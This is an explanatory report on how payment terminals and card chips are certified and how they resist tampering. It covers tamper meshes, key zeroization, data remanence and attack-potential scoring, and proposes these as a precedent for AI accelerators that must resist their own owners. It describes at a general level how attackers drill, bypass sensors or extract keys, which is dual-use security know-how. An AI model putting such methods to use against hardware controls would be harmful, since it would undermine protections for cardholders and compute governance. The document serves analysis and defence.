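# Payment-card terminal and chip certification as a precedent for tamper-responsive AI hardware

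## What is certified, by whom, and how the hardware reacts to tampering

A payment terminal is the machine on a shop counter that reads a bank card and takes a PIN. The card's chip is a small embedded computer. Both hold cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that banks use to tell real cards, terminals and transactions from fake ones. Banks cannot supervise the people who handle this hardware, including shopkeepers, temporary staff, customers and occasionally thieves. The card industry therefore has independent laboratories attack samples of each design, rather than relying on the manufacturer's word that it is secure. The industry's certifying bodies approve the designs that resist these attacks well enough.

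Two organisations run most of the certification of payment-card chips and terminals. EMVCo, which the large card networks own, maintains the EMV (Europay, Mastercard and Visa) specifications for chip cards and issues security certificates for card chips. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes security standards for the rest of the payment chain. One of them, PIN Transaction Security for point-of-interaction devices (PCI PTS POI), covers terminals, PIN pads and card readers. JCB, MasterCard and Visa jointly approved PIN entry devices until PCI SSC took over in 2008.

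### Where the secrets sit during a purchase

When a customer pays in a shop with a chip card and a PIN, the terminal powers the chip through contacts in the reader and reads the card data: the account number, the expiry date and certificates that authenticate the card's keys. This data needs protection, even though much of it is printed on the card. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008), a Cambridge study of two terminals then in wide use in Britain, pointed out that the chip on a British card also held a copy of the magnetic stripe and sent it to the terminal for compatibility with older equipment. A criminal with that copy and the PIN could make a stripe card and withdraw cash in a country whose cash machines did not yet read chips.

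Next the terminal checks that the card is genuine. It sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip answers with a signature made with its private key. The terminal can verify the signature using the certificates, so the two devices don't need to share a secret. *EMV Security*, a short 2025 guide from EMVCo, explains that the chip also produces a code for the issuer, the bank that issued the card. The chip computes this code with a secret session key, and the code is valid for only one transaction.

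A PIN can be checked online by the issuer or offline by the card. In an online check, the terminal encrypts the PIN and sends it to the issuer through the shop's bank, the acquirer. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) require the device to encrypt the PIN internally as soon as the customer finishes entering it. In an offline check, the terminal passes the PIN to the card, and the chip compares it with the one in its memory. Some cards accept an encrypted PIN. Others need the PIN in clear text, so the reader has to decrypt it and send it to the chip unprotected. The British system of 2008 used clear text. EMVCo is now retiring the practice in stages. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the plaintext PIN at unattended machines among the first features to be removed, and in its newsletter for the second quarter of 2026 EMVCo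 gave the industry more flexibility in how to phase it out.

The card's private key and the secret material for its session keys stay in the chip. The terminal holds the keys that encrypt PINs, and often account data, on the way to the bank. The bank keeps its own master keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-protected boxes that are much more expensive than a terminal. The 2022 requirements set a minimum effort for a successful attack, measured in points. The minimum is highest for the terminal's PIN keys, lower for the keypad and lower again for an ordinary chip-card reader. This ordering makes sense given what an attacker would gain from each. A bug planted in a card reader captures data from customers who use it afterwards, whereas a stolen PIN key may decrypt traffic that the thief has recorded elsewhere.

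### Who approves what

No single certificate covers the whole purchase. The approvals divide roughly as follows.

| Product | Approving body | Subject of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, PIN pad or card reader | PCI SSC | Physical and logical security, up to the first loading of payment keys |
| Bank's hardware security module | PCI SSC, under a sister standard | Physical and logical security |
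| Card chip | EMVCo | Security of the integrated circuit |
| Card platform | EMVCo | Security of the chip together with its operating software |
| Finished card | Each card network | The card as the bank will issue it under the network's brand |
| Terminal's EMV functions | EMVCo | Correct and compatible operation; no judgement on physical security |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS Point of Interaction (POI)* page shows that the terminal standard covers countertop terminals, encrypting PIN pads for cash machines, separate secure card readers, and readers that work with an ordinary phone or tablet. The standard uses "physical security" for protection against attempts to get into the device or plant something in it, and "logical security" for protection against misuse that doesn't involve opening the case. Under the 2022 requirements, a terminal must check the cryptographic authenticity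 of new firmware (its built-in software) and delete any update that fails the check. It must test its own integrity at start-up and at least once a day. It must also refuse to encrypt or decrypt arbitrary data with a PIN key, because doing so on request would expose much of what the key protects.

PCI SSC also has card standards, but they cover the firms that make cards and load them with customers' data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) places these standards in a separate "Card" family. EMVCo approves the chip itself. According to EMVCo's *Chip & Platform Approval Process*, the manufacturer registers the product and pays a fee, a laboratory submits a report with a vulnerability analysis and penetration test results, and EMVCo reviews the report and issues a numbered certificate. Integrated circuits and platforms have separate number series. EMVCo may also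 require an audit of the sites where the manufacturer develops and produces the chip.

The approval in the last row of the table is easy to mistake for a security certification, because terminal makers need it too and also get it from EMVCo. It is based on functional tests. Level 1 tests the electrical or radio link between card and terminal, Level 2 tests the payment software that runs the transaction, and Level 3 tests how an installed terminal works with a particular network's systems. Because the tests are meant to ensure that a card issued in one country works in a shop in another, a terminal could pass all of them with its keys stored in an unprotected memory chip.

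The PCI Security Standards Council's approval covers a terminal only until it reaches the facility that loads the first payment keys or puts the device into service. After that, the acquirer and its agents are responsible under the card networks' operating rules and a separate PCI standard for handling PINs. Even before key loading, the 2022 requirements only ask the manufacturer to answer questions about storage and transport, and nobody currently validates the answers. The Council also does not compel anyone to buy an approved terminal. Its *Approved PTS Devices* page urges merchants to do so and adds that some payment brands require it. The certificate has force because it is a condition of access to the card networks, which a shop that wants to take cards has little choice but to accept.

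### What a terminal does when somebody opens it

Physical protection comes in three varieties, which designers usually combine. Tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has opened it, for instance by a seal that tears. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open because of locks, metal barriers, unusual screw heads or a block of hard resin around the circuits ("potting"). Tamper-responsive hardware has sensors that detect an opening and a circuit that acts on it. Drimer and colleagues, who set out these definitions, say it is difficult to make a seal that an attacker cannot trivially bypass. They add that a seal has very little value if the people who see it have no training in what to look for, as is the case with customers at a till.

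The 2022 terminal standard requires mechanisms that, when a device is penetrated, make it "immediately inoperable" and automatically and immediately erase its sensitive data, so that recovering the data is infeasible. The listed means of entry include drills, lasers, chemical solvents, lifted covers, split seams and ventilation openings.

The Ingenico i3300, one of the two terminals that Drimer and colleagues took apart, is an old model but a good example of how tamper-detection parts work together. Four star-head screws hold its two plastic shells together. Separating the shells releases a switch, which breaks a monitored circuit. The upper shell also presses down four other contacts, which trigger the alarm if the keypad panel comes off. A conductive ring connected to the battery surrounds these contacts, presumably to prevent an attacker from bridging a contact by injecting a conductive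 liquid.

An attacker who drills through the case instead of opening it reaches the tamper mesh, a dense pattern of fine conductive tracks. In the i3300, the mesh fills one layer of the circuit board, and an extra wall of mesh shields the case switch from the side. A drill bit that goes through the layer will cut a track or press two together, and either makes the electrical signal differ from what the monitoring circuit expects. The processor sits deeper, in resin, with a coarser mesh wrapped around it.

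All of these sensors report to a supervisory circuit that runs continuously. A small battery powers the circuit when the terminal is unplugged, so a thief cannot disable it by disconnecting the terminal before opening it. The same battery powers the memory that holds the keys. This memory is volatile, so it loses its contents without power. When a sensor trips, the circuit erases the keys, which is called zeroization. The terminal can then no longer encrypt a PIN in a form that the bank will accept, so it cannot take payments, even if the case is closed again. Somebody with the proper authority has to inspect it and load new keys, or scrap it.

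This response harms honest owners too, because the circuit cannot distinguish drilling from a crack caused by a bad fall, and a flat battery also wipes the keys. The harm to a shop is modest, since the merchant goes without a cheap device for a few days until the bank sends another.

The second terminal in the study, the Dione Xtreme, was built quite differently. Its maker had ultrasonically welded the case at seven joints and fitted one simple contact to detect opening, but no mesh to protect against drilling from the rear. But its keypad and main processor shared a single block of resin, which made keystrokes harder to intercept than on the Ingenico. Both models had passed Visa's evaluation for PIN entry devices. Drimer and colleagues found the cryptographic keys in both fairly well protected, and instead criticized the unencrypted line between card and terminal.

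This is partly a matter of price, since a terminal has to guard other people's secrets without supervision and still be affordable for corner shops. For comparison, Drimer and colleagues describe the IBM 4758, a high-end security module. Its mesh has several layers of non-metallic conductive grids, set in a compound that looks and reacts chemically much like the grids, which makes the two hard to tell apart and even harder to separate. A hard metal shell encloses the assembly.

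### Why cutting the power may not be enough

The simplest way to erase volatile memory, called passive zeroization, is to disconnect it from the battery and let the contents fade. In active zeroization, the circuit overwrites the keys with other data. The difference matters because memory cells tend to retain traces of their contents after losing power, an effect called data remanence.

Drimer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which keys can survive when a tamper response cuts power to the memory. First, at extreme temperatures or voltages, memory may keep its contents for seconds or even minutes after losing power, so an attacker who creates those conditions before setting off the alarm could still find the keys intact. Second, a key stored in the same cells for a long time can leave a physical imprint through ion contamination, the migration of metal atoms and similar ageing processes.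 Cutting the power does not erase this imprint.

Overwriting deals with the first problem if the circuit has enough energy left after the alarm to finish. The battery is therefore part of the security design and itself a target. Sensors that detect abnormal cold, heat or voltage before anybody touches the case also help. Under the 2022 requirements, temperatures or voltages outside the stated operating range must not compromise the device, and it must not be feasible to recover erased data. The manufacturer chooses how to achieve this.

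### The card chip, which has no battery

Nearly everything in a terminal's defence depends on that battery, which a card chip lacks. The chip draws power from the terminal, through the contacts or a contactless reader's radio field, only for the second or so that a payment takes. Its keys have to survive for years in a wallet, so they are stored in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.

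A chip can therefore react to an attack only while it is running. Chips have sensors, typically for light, supply voltage, clock speed and temperature, and a chip that detects something abnormal may reset itself, stop operating or disable itself permanently. But an attacker who has the card can leave the power off, remove the chip from the plastic, strip away its packaging and study it under a microscope for weeks without the sensors detecting anything.

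For that part of the attack, the designer has to rely on resistance. Metal shields cover the sensitive circuits, and in many designs the shield also carries signals that the chip checks whenever it has power. The chip encrypts what it writes to memory, so an attacker who manages to read the cells sees only scrambled data and still has to find the key. The features the attacker is looking for are also extremely small. Extraction is still possible, and the certificate does not promise otherwise. EMVCo says its evaluations aim, where applicable, for a "High" level of resistance to known attacks, on a scale that the wider smartcard industry uses.

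An attacker has to get past the terminal's sensors before the circuit can erase the keys, and a mistake loses the keys in that unit. The card gives him plenty of time, but the equipment and skill he needs are expensive and the reward is small, because each card has its own keys and breaking one normally opens only one account.

Since 2025 the terminal rules have left some room for the card chip's approach. *Just Published* (Malone, 2025), a summary of version 7.0 of the standard, mentions a new allowance for keys that a terminal does not erase on tampering. The system must use forward secrecy, so that capturing a current key does not unlock earlier messages, and an attacker must be unable to extract the key without destroying the processor that uses it. A thief might still get a key out, but he could not use it to read old traffic or put the same terminal back into service. The change is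 narrow, but it shows that PCI SSC accepts ways of protecting a key other than erasure.

### How many devices, and how many approvals

More than 15.6 billion EMV chip cards were in circulation at the end of 2025, according to EMVCo, up from 10.8 billion at the end of 2020 (EMVCo, 2021). Chip transactions made up 97% of in-person card payments in 2025. EMVCo's *Deployment Statistics* credits the data to the card networks American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Manufacturers shipped 2.95 billion EMV cards in 2025, 3.5% fewer than in 2024, according to ABI Research's *Payment Cards Market Stagnation Is Here*. At that rate, the world replaces its stock of cards about once every five years, so a weakness in an old chip design eventually leaves circulation with the cards that carry it.

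Terminals are harder to count. The European Central Bank reports 20.6 million point-of-sale terminals in the euro area for 2024. IoT M2M Council's *Cellular PoS terminals to push 250m by 2029* cites an estimate by the research firm Berg Insight that 84.9 million small mobile readers, which usually work with a phone, were in use worldwide in 2025. Nilson Report's *POS Terminal Manufacturer Shipments Worldwide* puts shipments of all validated terminals in 2024 at 128.1 million. This figure covers one year's shipments, not terminals in use. It also cannot be taken as a count of terminals with PTS approval, because the standard named is PCI's Data Security Standard, which covers the handling of card data generally. The number in service worldwide is probably well above a hundred million, but these sources do not support a more exact figure.

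EMVCo reports 11,627 approved and evaluated products at the end of 2025, including 1,406 published that year, but this total combines security evaluations with tests of performance and compatibility. For security evaluations alone, the 2025 guide gives much smaller figures of more than 900 card products and more than 190 mobile ones, with over 2,300 certificates issued to date. There are presumably more certificates than products because products come back for renewal. PCI SSC publishes a searchable list of approved terminals, but its annual report gives no total.

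A laboratory examines a few samples of a card product, and the industry then trusts every copy. If the 15.6 billion cards were divided equally among the 900 or so card products, each product would account for about 17 million. The most popular designs probably account for many more, because the real distribution is surely very uneven and some of the evaluated products must be out of production by now.

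### The same problem in an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as the graphics chips in large data centres. Its owner normally wants full control over it, but a government might want the chip to enforce a limit, for example on where it may operate or how many other chips it may work with. A developer might also want it to keep the key to an encrypted model secret from the company that runs the machine. In both cases the chip would have to resist the party that owns it and has physical access to it. The payment industry has dealt with a mild form of this conflict for decades. Drimer and colleagues observe that the merchant buys the terminal, from a list the banks approve, but the terminal's job is to protect the cardholder. The 2022 requirements require a PIN to stay secret from anyone who monitors the terminal's sounds, emissions or power consumption,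 even with the sales clerk's help. An accelerator's owner could have far more to gain than a dishonest shopkeeper, as well as more money, better engineers and unlimited time alone with the hardware.

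## How the rules score the cost of an attack

The payment industry's rules assign points for the money, skill and time alone with a device that an attack requires. Evaluators call the total the attack potential, and a higher total means a harder attack. When a laboratory finds a way into a terminal, it adds up the points and compares the total with a minimum, which depends on what the attack would expose. If the total is below the minimum, the design fails.

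The rules split each attack into two phases. Identification covers inventing the attack and showing that it works on one device. Exploitation covers repeating it on another device from written instructions. The distinction matters because a criminal who buys the instructions can skip most of the research.

### The minimum scores for terminals

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements, v6.1* (2022) set these minimums, among others:

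| Attack | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the keys that protect PINs, by penetrating the device | 35 | 15 |
| Extracting the keys that protect account data, by penetrating the device | 26 | 13 |
| Planting a bug in the PIN keypad | 26 | 13 |
| Working out PIN digits from sound, electromagnetic emissions or power use | 26 | 13 |
| Altering sensitive data or the functions that handle it | 26 | 13 |
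| Penetrating the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Altering on-screen prompts so that customers reveal their PINs | 18 | 9 |
| Reading magnetic-stripe or contactless account data | 16 | 8 |

A design has to meet both minimums. Suppose an attack on the PIN keys scored 30 points for working it out and 8 for repeating it. The total of 38 is above 35, but the design would still fail because repeating the attack with instructions scores less than 15.

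In most rows the exploitation minimum is exactly half the total, but the PIN keys are an exception. Their total is 9 points higher than the keypad's, while their exploitation minimum is only 2 points higher. The other 7 points can come from the initial research. Once someone has written working instructions for the attack, the rules require only slightly more protection for the PIN keys than for the keypad.

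The chip-card reader also has an exception for small readers that work with a merchant's phone or tablet. This type, which the Council calls a "secure card reader – PIN", needs 26 and 13 points instead of 20 and 10, presumably because an ordinary phone has no tamper protection of its own and the card reader has to provide more of the protection.

The row on prompts covers an attack that doesn't involve tampering with the keypad or the cryptographic keys. Many terminals also use the keypad for numbers other than PINs, and these digits may leave the device unencrypted. An attacker who can change the message on the screen could replace a request for one of these numbers with a request for the PIN, and collect the PIN unencrypted. A manufacturer can comply either by meeting the 18-point minimum or by putting all such messages under the control of the terminal's cryptographic unit, so the minimum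 doesn't apply to every approved terminal.

Two important requirements have no score. One is the general duty to detect tampering and erase secrets. Recovery of the erased data must be "infeasible", but the requirement doesn't define this with a number. The omission matters less because an attacker who wants the keys or the keypad usually has to get past the same sensors, and that effort counts towards the 35 or 26 points.

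The other unscored requirement covers keys that leak through a device's emissions or fluctuations in its power use. The PCI Security Standards Council requires only that nobody can "feasibly" recover keys this way, and the laboratory has to decide what is feasible without a minimum score. This is odd because the same kind of eavesdropping must score at least 26 points when the target is a PIN digit, and a leaked key could expose many PINs.

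### How the minimums have changed

The Council has issued a new major version of the standard every three to five years since 2010. It promises to review the minimum scores periodically because attack techniques improve. Most of the changes that are easy to trace concern what the scores apply to.

The higher minimum for readers that work with phones dates from the version 5 series. According to an analysis by the consultancy Grant Thornton, the Council set the minimum at 26 and 13 when it created this class of reader, and kept 20 and 10 for the others. Both pairs still applied in version 6.1.

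In 2020 the PCI Security Standards Council split two of its central requirements. Its *PCI PTS POI* (2020), a summary of the changes from version 5.1 to 6.0, shows that one split separated tamper detection from keypad protection, and the other separated invasive attacks on keys from non-invasive ones. Of the four resulting requirements, only those on keypad protection and invasive attacks have scores in version 6.1. The Council also dropped its requirements for detecting the removal of a device.

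Version 6.1 followed in March 2022. The PCI Security Standards Council's *2022 PTS POI 6.1 Bulletin* (2022) lists updates on card-number formats, wireless communications and cryptographic methods, but does not mention any change to the scores.

Version 7.0, from May 2025, was a much larger revision. One draft described in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments* had more than 30 changes to requirements, and the final version had 59. Malone describes five of them, none of which is a new minimum score. The other 54 could easily include one, so the table above, which records version 6.1, may not match the current rules. Smaller revisions may become more common, since the terminal maker Ingenico (2026) reported in August that PCI was considering a series of minor updates to version 7 instead of a full revision in 2028.

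### Keys that a terminal may keep after tampering

The exception to key erasure in version 7.0, which Malone summarises, depends on forward secrecy and on extraction destroying the processor. In one design that provides forward secrecy, the terminal computes a new key for each transaction from the previous one, using a one-way function, which is infeasible to reverse. It then deletes the previous key. A thief who extracts the current key can work out later keys but not earlier ones. In another design, the terminal and the bank agree on a fresh random key for each session, and the terminal uses its permanent key only to prove its identity. Stealing the permanent key then doesn't help a thief decrypt recorded messages, because the session keys no longer exist.

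Without the condition about destruction, an attacker could copy the key, return the terminal to the shop and read its traffic while it kept working normally.

The exception is useful for keys permanently built into a processor, since the circuit may be unable to erase them. But the two conditions do not obviously stop a thief from loading the extracted key into other equipment and posing as the terminal. This might work until the bank learned that the real terminal was broken or missing and blocked its key. The same risk exists for any chip that proves its identity with a permanent key, so the exception is safest where somebody tracks the devices and can revoke their keys quickly.

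### How the EU converts effort into points

Applying the minimums requires a table that converts effort into points. PCI's table is in an appendix to the Derived Test Requirements, a companion document that Malone lists as part of the Council's document library. The European Union has a similar method for equipment with its electronics inside a protective enclosure. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the points and explains the reasoning behind them. The guide belongs to an EU certification scheme based on Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation.

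EU and PCI scores are not interchangeable, even though PCI requires an attack on PIN keys to score at least 35 points and the EU's highest rating also starts at 35. The EU rates only the sum of the two phases, whereas PCI also sets a minimum for exploitation, and neither document gives a conversion between the two scales.

The EU's points are as follows, with identification before the slash and exploitation after it.

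| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Working time | Under an hour 0/0; up to a day 1/2; up to a week 2/3; up to a month 3/4; longer 5/7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 1/1; expert 2/3; experts in several fields 5/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 3/4 |
| Samples of the device | Non-functional 1/1; functional 2/2; fully operational 4/4 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
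| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0/0; under an hour 1/1; under a day 2/3; a week or more 4/5 |

ENISA measures time in working hours, with 8 to a day, 40 to a week and 180 to a month. If a computer or measuring instrument can run unattended, the evaluator divides its running time by three, because it can work 24 hours a day rather than 8. A measurement that runs unattended for 72 hours therefore counts as 24 hours, or three working days.

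A proficient attacker knows the classic attacks on this kind of device, while an expert has professional experience with its hardware and the tools for attacking it. The highest level of expertise requires experts in clearly different fields, such as chemistry and microelectronics. Knowledge of the design is public if the manufacturer gives it to any customer, restricted if the manufacturer releases it on request and registers who receives it, and sensitive if it concerns the internal design. The evaluator scores the same information only once, because the first attacker passes it on in the instructions.

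The points for samples depend on how complete a device the attacker needs. A non-functional sample lacks its final firmware. A functional sample has the firmware but no real keys, so it cannot take payments. A fully operational sample is a terminal ready for use in a shop. The evaluator multiplies the points by 1.5 for two samples, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more than ten. For payment terminals, ENISA expects most attacks to need one or two samples for identification and one for exploitation.

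Standard equipment includes drills, soldering irons, microphones and tiny cameras. Computer-controlled milling machines and ordinary X-ray machines are specialised. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, made to order or subject to controls on its sale. If an attacker can rent a bespoke tool, the evaluator may have to treat it as specialised.

The window of opportunity measures how long the attacker needs access to the device while at risk of being caught. The points rise with the time needed, because a longer attack is riskier for the attacker. If the attack takes longer than the secret stays useful, for instance two weeks for a key that changes every week, the evaluator treats it as unworkable.

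The evaluator scores an attack as a whole rather than step by step, which keeps the points from piling up. If four steps each need an expert, the attack gets the expert points only once per phase. An attack also counts only if it gets the attacker something worth protecting, so opening the case is not enough by itself.

The rating depends on the total points from both phases. A device with fewer than 14 points receives no rating. The levels are "basic" from 14 to 15.5 points, "enhanced-basic" from 16 to 24.5, "moderate" from 25 to 34.5, and "high" from 35. Each level indicates the strongest attacker that the device can resist.

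When ENISA published this version, national certification authorities had endorsed it but the European Commission had not yet adopted it. The Commission had adopted an earlier version in January 2024. The main change between the two versions was to the factor for samples, so scores from different versions may not be comparable, even within the same scheme.

### A worked score

Suppose an expert spends up to a month finding a way past a terminal's tamper sensors, using a specialised machine, some restricted documents and two functional samples. A thief then follows her instructions on a terminal in use in a shop. He needs proficient skills, the same kind of machine and up to a day.

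| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Up to a month | 3 | Up to a day | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 2 | Proficient | 1 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Samples | Two functional (2 × 1.5) | 3 | One fully operational | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Under a day | 3 |
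| **Total** | | **13** | | **14** |

The sum is 27, which rates as "moderate". The expert gets no points for window of opportunity because she works on her own samples in private, while the thief gets three because he must spend hours with somebody else's device.

If the attacker owns the terminal, he can work on it at home for as long as he likes, so the three points for the window disappear. The sum falls to 24 and the rating drops one level to "enhanced-basic", although the terminal and the method of attack are the same. The rating depends on who the attacker is, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying a terminal's score to AI hardware with an untrusted owner.

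An attack by the owner still scores 4 points for a fully operational sample, although he already has one, because ENISA scores the sample by its condition, regardless of how the attacker got it. The multiplier for extra samples overstates the owner's difficulty even more. If the expert had needed six functional samples instead of two, identification would have scored 8 points for samples instead of 3. Losing six devices is a real obstacle for someone who has to steal them one at a time, but it would hardly matter to a company with thousands.

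### The smartcard scale

Card chips have their own scale, which assumes that the attacker already has the chip. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the points. ENISA took the method from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a document of the European certification authorities. This scale, too, adds the scores for identification and exploitation.

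| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Working time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9 in identification |
| Number of samples | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
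| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Special test samples | 0 to 9 in identification; not allowed in exploitation |

This scale does not score window of opportunity, because the attacker can obtain cards and analyse them without a time limit. It therefore already accounts for the access an untrusted owner would have. Expertise adds more points than on the scale for enclosures, and samples add fewer. An attacker can use up to nine cards without adding a point.

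On this scale, the same time, skills, knowledge, samples and equipment as in the worked example would again score 13 points for identification, but only 9 for exploitation. The total would be 22, compared with 27 for the thief and 24 for the owner on the other scale. No laboratory would rate a terminal's case this way. But if two tables that the same agency published in the same month can differ by this much, there is little hope of translating a PCI score into either.

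The smartcard guide also sets the number of samples above which an attack is impractical. This limit depends on *n*, the number of chips the manufacturer expects to make. It is the lower of 2,000 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²) for identification, and the lower of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³) for exploitation. In ENISA's example of a run of 20,000 chips, the limits are 1,025 and 248. For a bank-card chip made by the million, they are 2,000 and 500. These limits are sensible for an attacker who has to collect bank cards, but a large data centre operator could own more than 500 accelerators of the same model.

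The last row of the table covers test samples that speed up the laboratory's work. They may let the evaluator run software without the usual protections or choose the secret key in advance. He can then find weak spots without destroying one chip after another, and see at once whether he has recovered the key. A real attacker might not be able to get such a sample, so the evaluator calculates the score twice, once for an attack with the sample and once for an attack without it, and normally uses the lower result. The sample itself adds up to 9 points, depending on how closely the manufacturer guards it. This accounts for the possibility that somebody steals a development version or bribes an employee to supply one.

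The rules treat shared secrets especially strictly. If all chips of one design contain the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, exploitation normally scores zero, because the attack instructions can include the key. Keys that differ from card to card are much safer. ENISA gives the example of a card for an online system that blocks lost cards within days. An attack that takes a week to extract that card's individual key is impractical, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card contains a key for the whole system.

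EMVCo aims for a "High" level of resistance on the smartcard industry's scale. Ratings on that scale measure resistance to a person who holds the card, so EMVCo's target is a closer precedent for hardware with an untrusted owner than a terminal's score is. However, that target applies to a small chip that does only a few jobs, and a large AI processor would give an attacker many more places to start.

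### Where the scores can mislead

Points can't be compared directly with what a thief might earn. Visa's older criterion for PIN entry devices allowed that comparison because it was a sum of money, $25,000. On the smartcard scale, a tool that costs between €10,000 and €200,000 is normally classed as specialised, so a €12,000 tool adds as many points as a €190,000 one. A tool that costs more than €200,000 is classed as bespoke and adds only two more points in each phase, even if it costs €5 million.

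ENISA warns that these are purchase prices, not the cost of an attack. A laboratory that already owns the machine pays very little to use it again, and a criminal may be able to rent it. Time is also scored in broad bands. On the scale for enclosures, seven weeks and two years of work both earn the points for "longer than a month". The smartcard scale adds a level for more than four months, but only if the evaluator can justify it with measurements. A score therefore doesn't directly give the break-even point, the number of devices at which an attack becomes profitable.

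The boundaries between levels depend on expert judgement, and a small difference can change the rating. In the worked example, the owner's attack scores 24. If the evaluator decided that following the instructions took an expert rather than a proficient person, the score would be 26 and the rating would go back up to "moderate". ENISA says that nobody can draw a clear line between standard, specialised and bespoke equipment, and calls its list of tools a general guideline. Its two guides classify some tools differently. The guide for enclosures lists focused ion beam systems, which can cut and rewire the inside of a chip, as specialised, while the smartcard guide treats the low-end ones as specialised and the high-end ones as bespoke. For the window of opportunity, no level covers an attack that needs access for more than a day but less than a week.

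Under the EU guides, the evaluator often estimates the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full, and records the reasons for the estimate. The manufacturer can challenge those reasons, and if the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides. This seems a reasonable way to handle close cases. But the manufacturer has an interest in making every attack look difficult, and an outsider who sees only the final rating cannot tell how close the argument was.

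A design's score can also fall without anyone discovering a new flaw in it, so a design that passed comfortably might fail a few years later. An evaluator can count the time and expertise that went into inventing a new type of attack, but only until a date the certification body chooses. After that, the method counts as known and its development earns no more points. Tools also become cheaper and easier to find, and ENISA expects to revise its equipment lists for this reason.

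The most serious weakness is that a laboratory can only score attacks it has thought of. The rating depends on the easiest attack the evaluator found. If an easier one exists, the device is weaker than its rating, however carefully the points were added up. Apart from scoring mistakes, the rating is therefore an upper limit on the device's resistance. ENISA tries to reduce this problem with lists of attacks to consider. The list for enclosures covers the case, sensors, resin, mesh, backup battery and the processor that responds to tampering. It leaves advice on scoring software attacks for a later revision, which is a large omission for any device that runs complicated software.

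Time also limits the search. ENISA writes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a smartcard product. A well-funded attacker can keep looking for years. The evaluator can estimate how long a known attack would take if they continued, but not the cost of an attack they would have found in the fourth month.

The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that an attacker with enough time and effort can defeat almost any physical barrier. It describes its requirements as a way to make fraud less likely and limit its consequences, not to eliminate it, and it weighs the benefit of each protection against what manufacturers can afford to build. This approach suits payments, because banks can absorb some fraud and a modest improvement in every terminal may prevent a lot of it. It is much weaker where a single successful attack could do most of the damage, for example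 if a thief needed only one copy of an AI model. Anyone who used the 35-point figure for such a device would also be adopting the payment industry's view of how much loss is acceptable.

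## How laboratories test products and how approvals end

The reliability of an attack score depends on how well the laboratory searched for attacks. The certifier, PCI SSC or EMVCo, relies on the laboratory's report, and EMVCo does no testing of its own (EMVCo, 2025).

### From a terminal's submission to its listing

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Device Testing and Approval Program Guide* (2020) is the most detailed public account of the terminal procedure. It dates from version 6.0 of the standard, so version 7.0 may have changed some details.

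The manufacturer picks a laboratory from the Council's list and agrees on a price and a test date with it. The manufacturer then fills in a form, answering "yes" or "not applicable" to each requirement, and the laboratory checks whether the answers are true. The Council does not accept a report with a "no" in it.

The laboratory receives three working terminals, equipment for simulating PIN payments, and whatever it needs to use the terminal's special modes, such as loading and erasing keys. It also receives circuit diagrams, descriptions of the functions that other companies' software can call, and records of how the manufacturer controls changes to its software. A thief who buys a terminal online has none of these materials, which partly make up for the evaluators' limited time.

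The laboratory must do its testing on its own premises, except that evaluators may check the manufacturer's procedures and, where necessary, its source code at the manufacturer's site. The laboratory runs all applicable tests on one fixed version of the terminal. These include side-channel tests, which check whether the device's emissions or power use reveal secrets, and fuzzing, which involves sending the device malformed input to check for faulty behavior.

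The laboratory scores each attack that works. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS POI Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 6* (2020), a binding supplement to the standard, limits the points a simple attack can earn. If the attacker only has to listen in on an ordinary USB or network cable, the laboratory counts time and expertise and no other factors.

If a terminal fails and the manufacturer has to change its hardware or firmware, testing starts again and the manufacturer pays again. Nobody can pause the tests to make repairs. To avoid this expense, a manufacturer can buy a preliminary assessment. Laboratories may explain how to meet the requirements but may not advise on the terminal's design. That distinction must be hard to enforce.

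Once a terminal passes, the manufacturer signs a consent form and the laboratory sends its report to the Council, which bases its decision solely on this report. The Council's reviewers have 14 calendar days to raise questions. If they have none, the Council lists the terminal on its website. If they do ask questions, they get another seven days after the laboratory has answered the last one acceptably. Any later questions must normally stay within the same area of security. The reviewers can also reject a poor report outright, and the laboratory then has to redo it.

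For each new approval, the Council requires and keeps two additional terminals with the same keys and software as the test samples. In 2020 laboratories sent them to a Mastercard office in Knutsford, England. Keeping them costs little and lets the Council try attack techniques devised after the evaluation or investigate a breach in the field.

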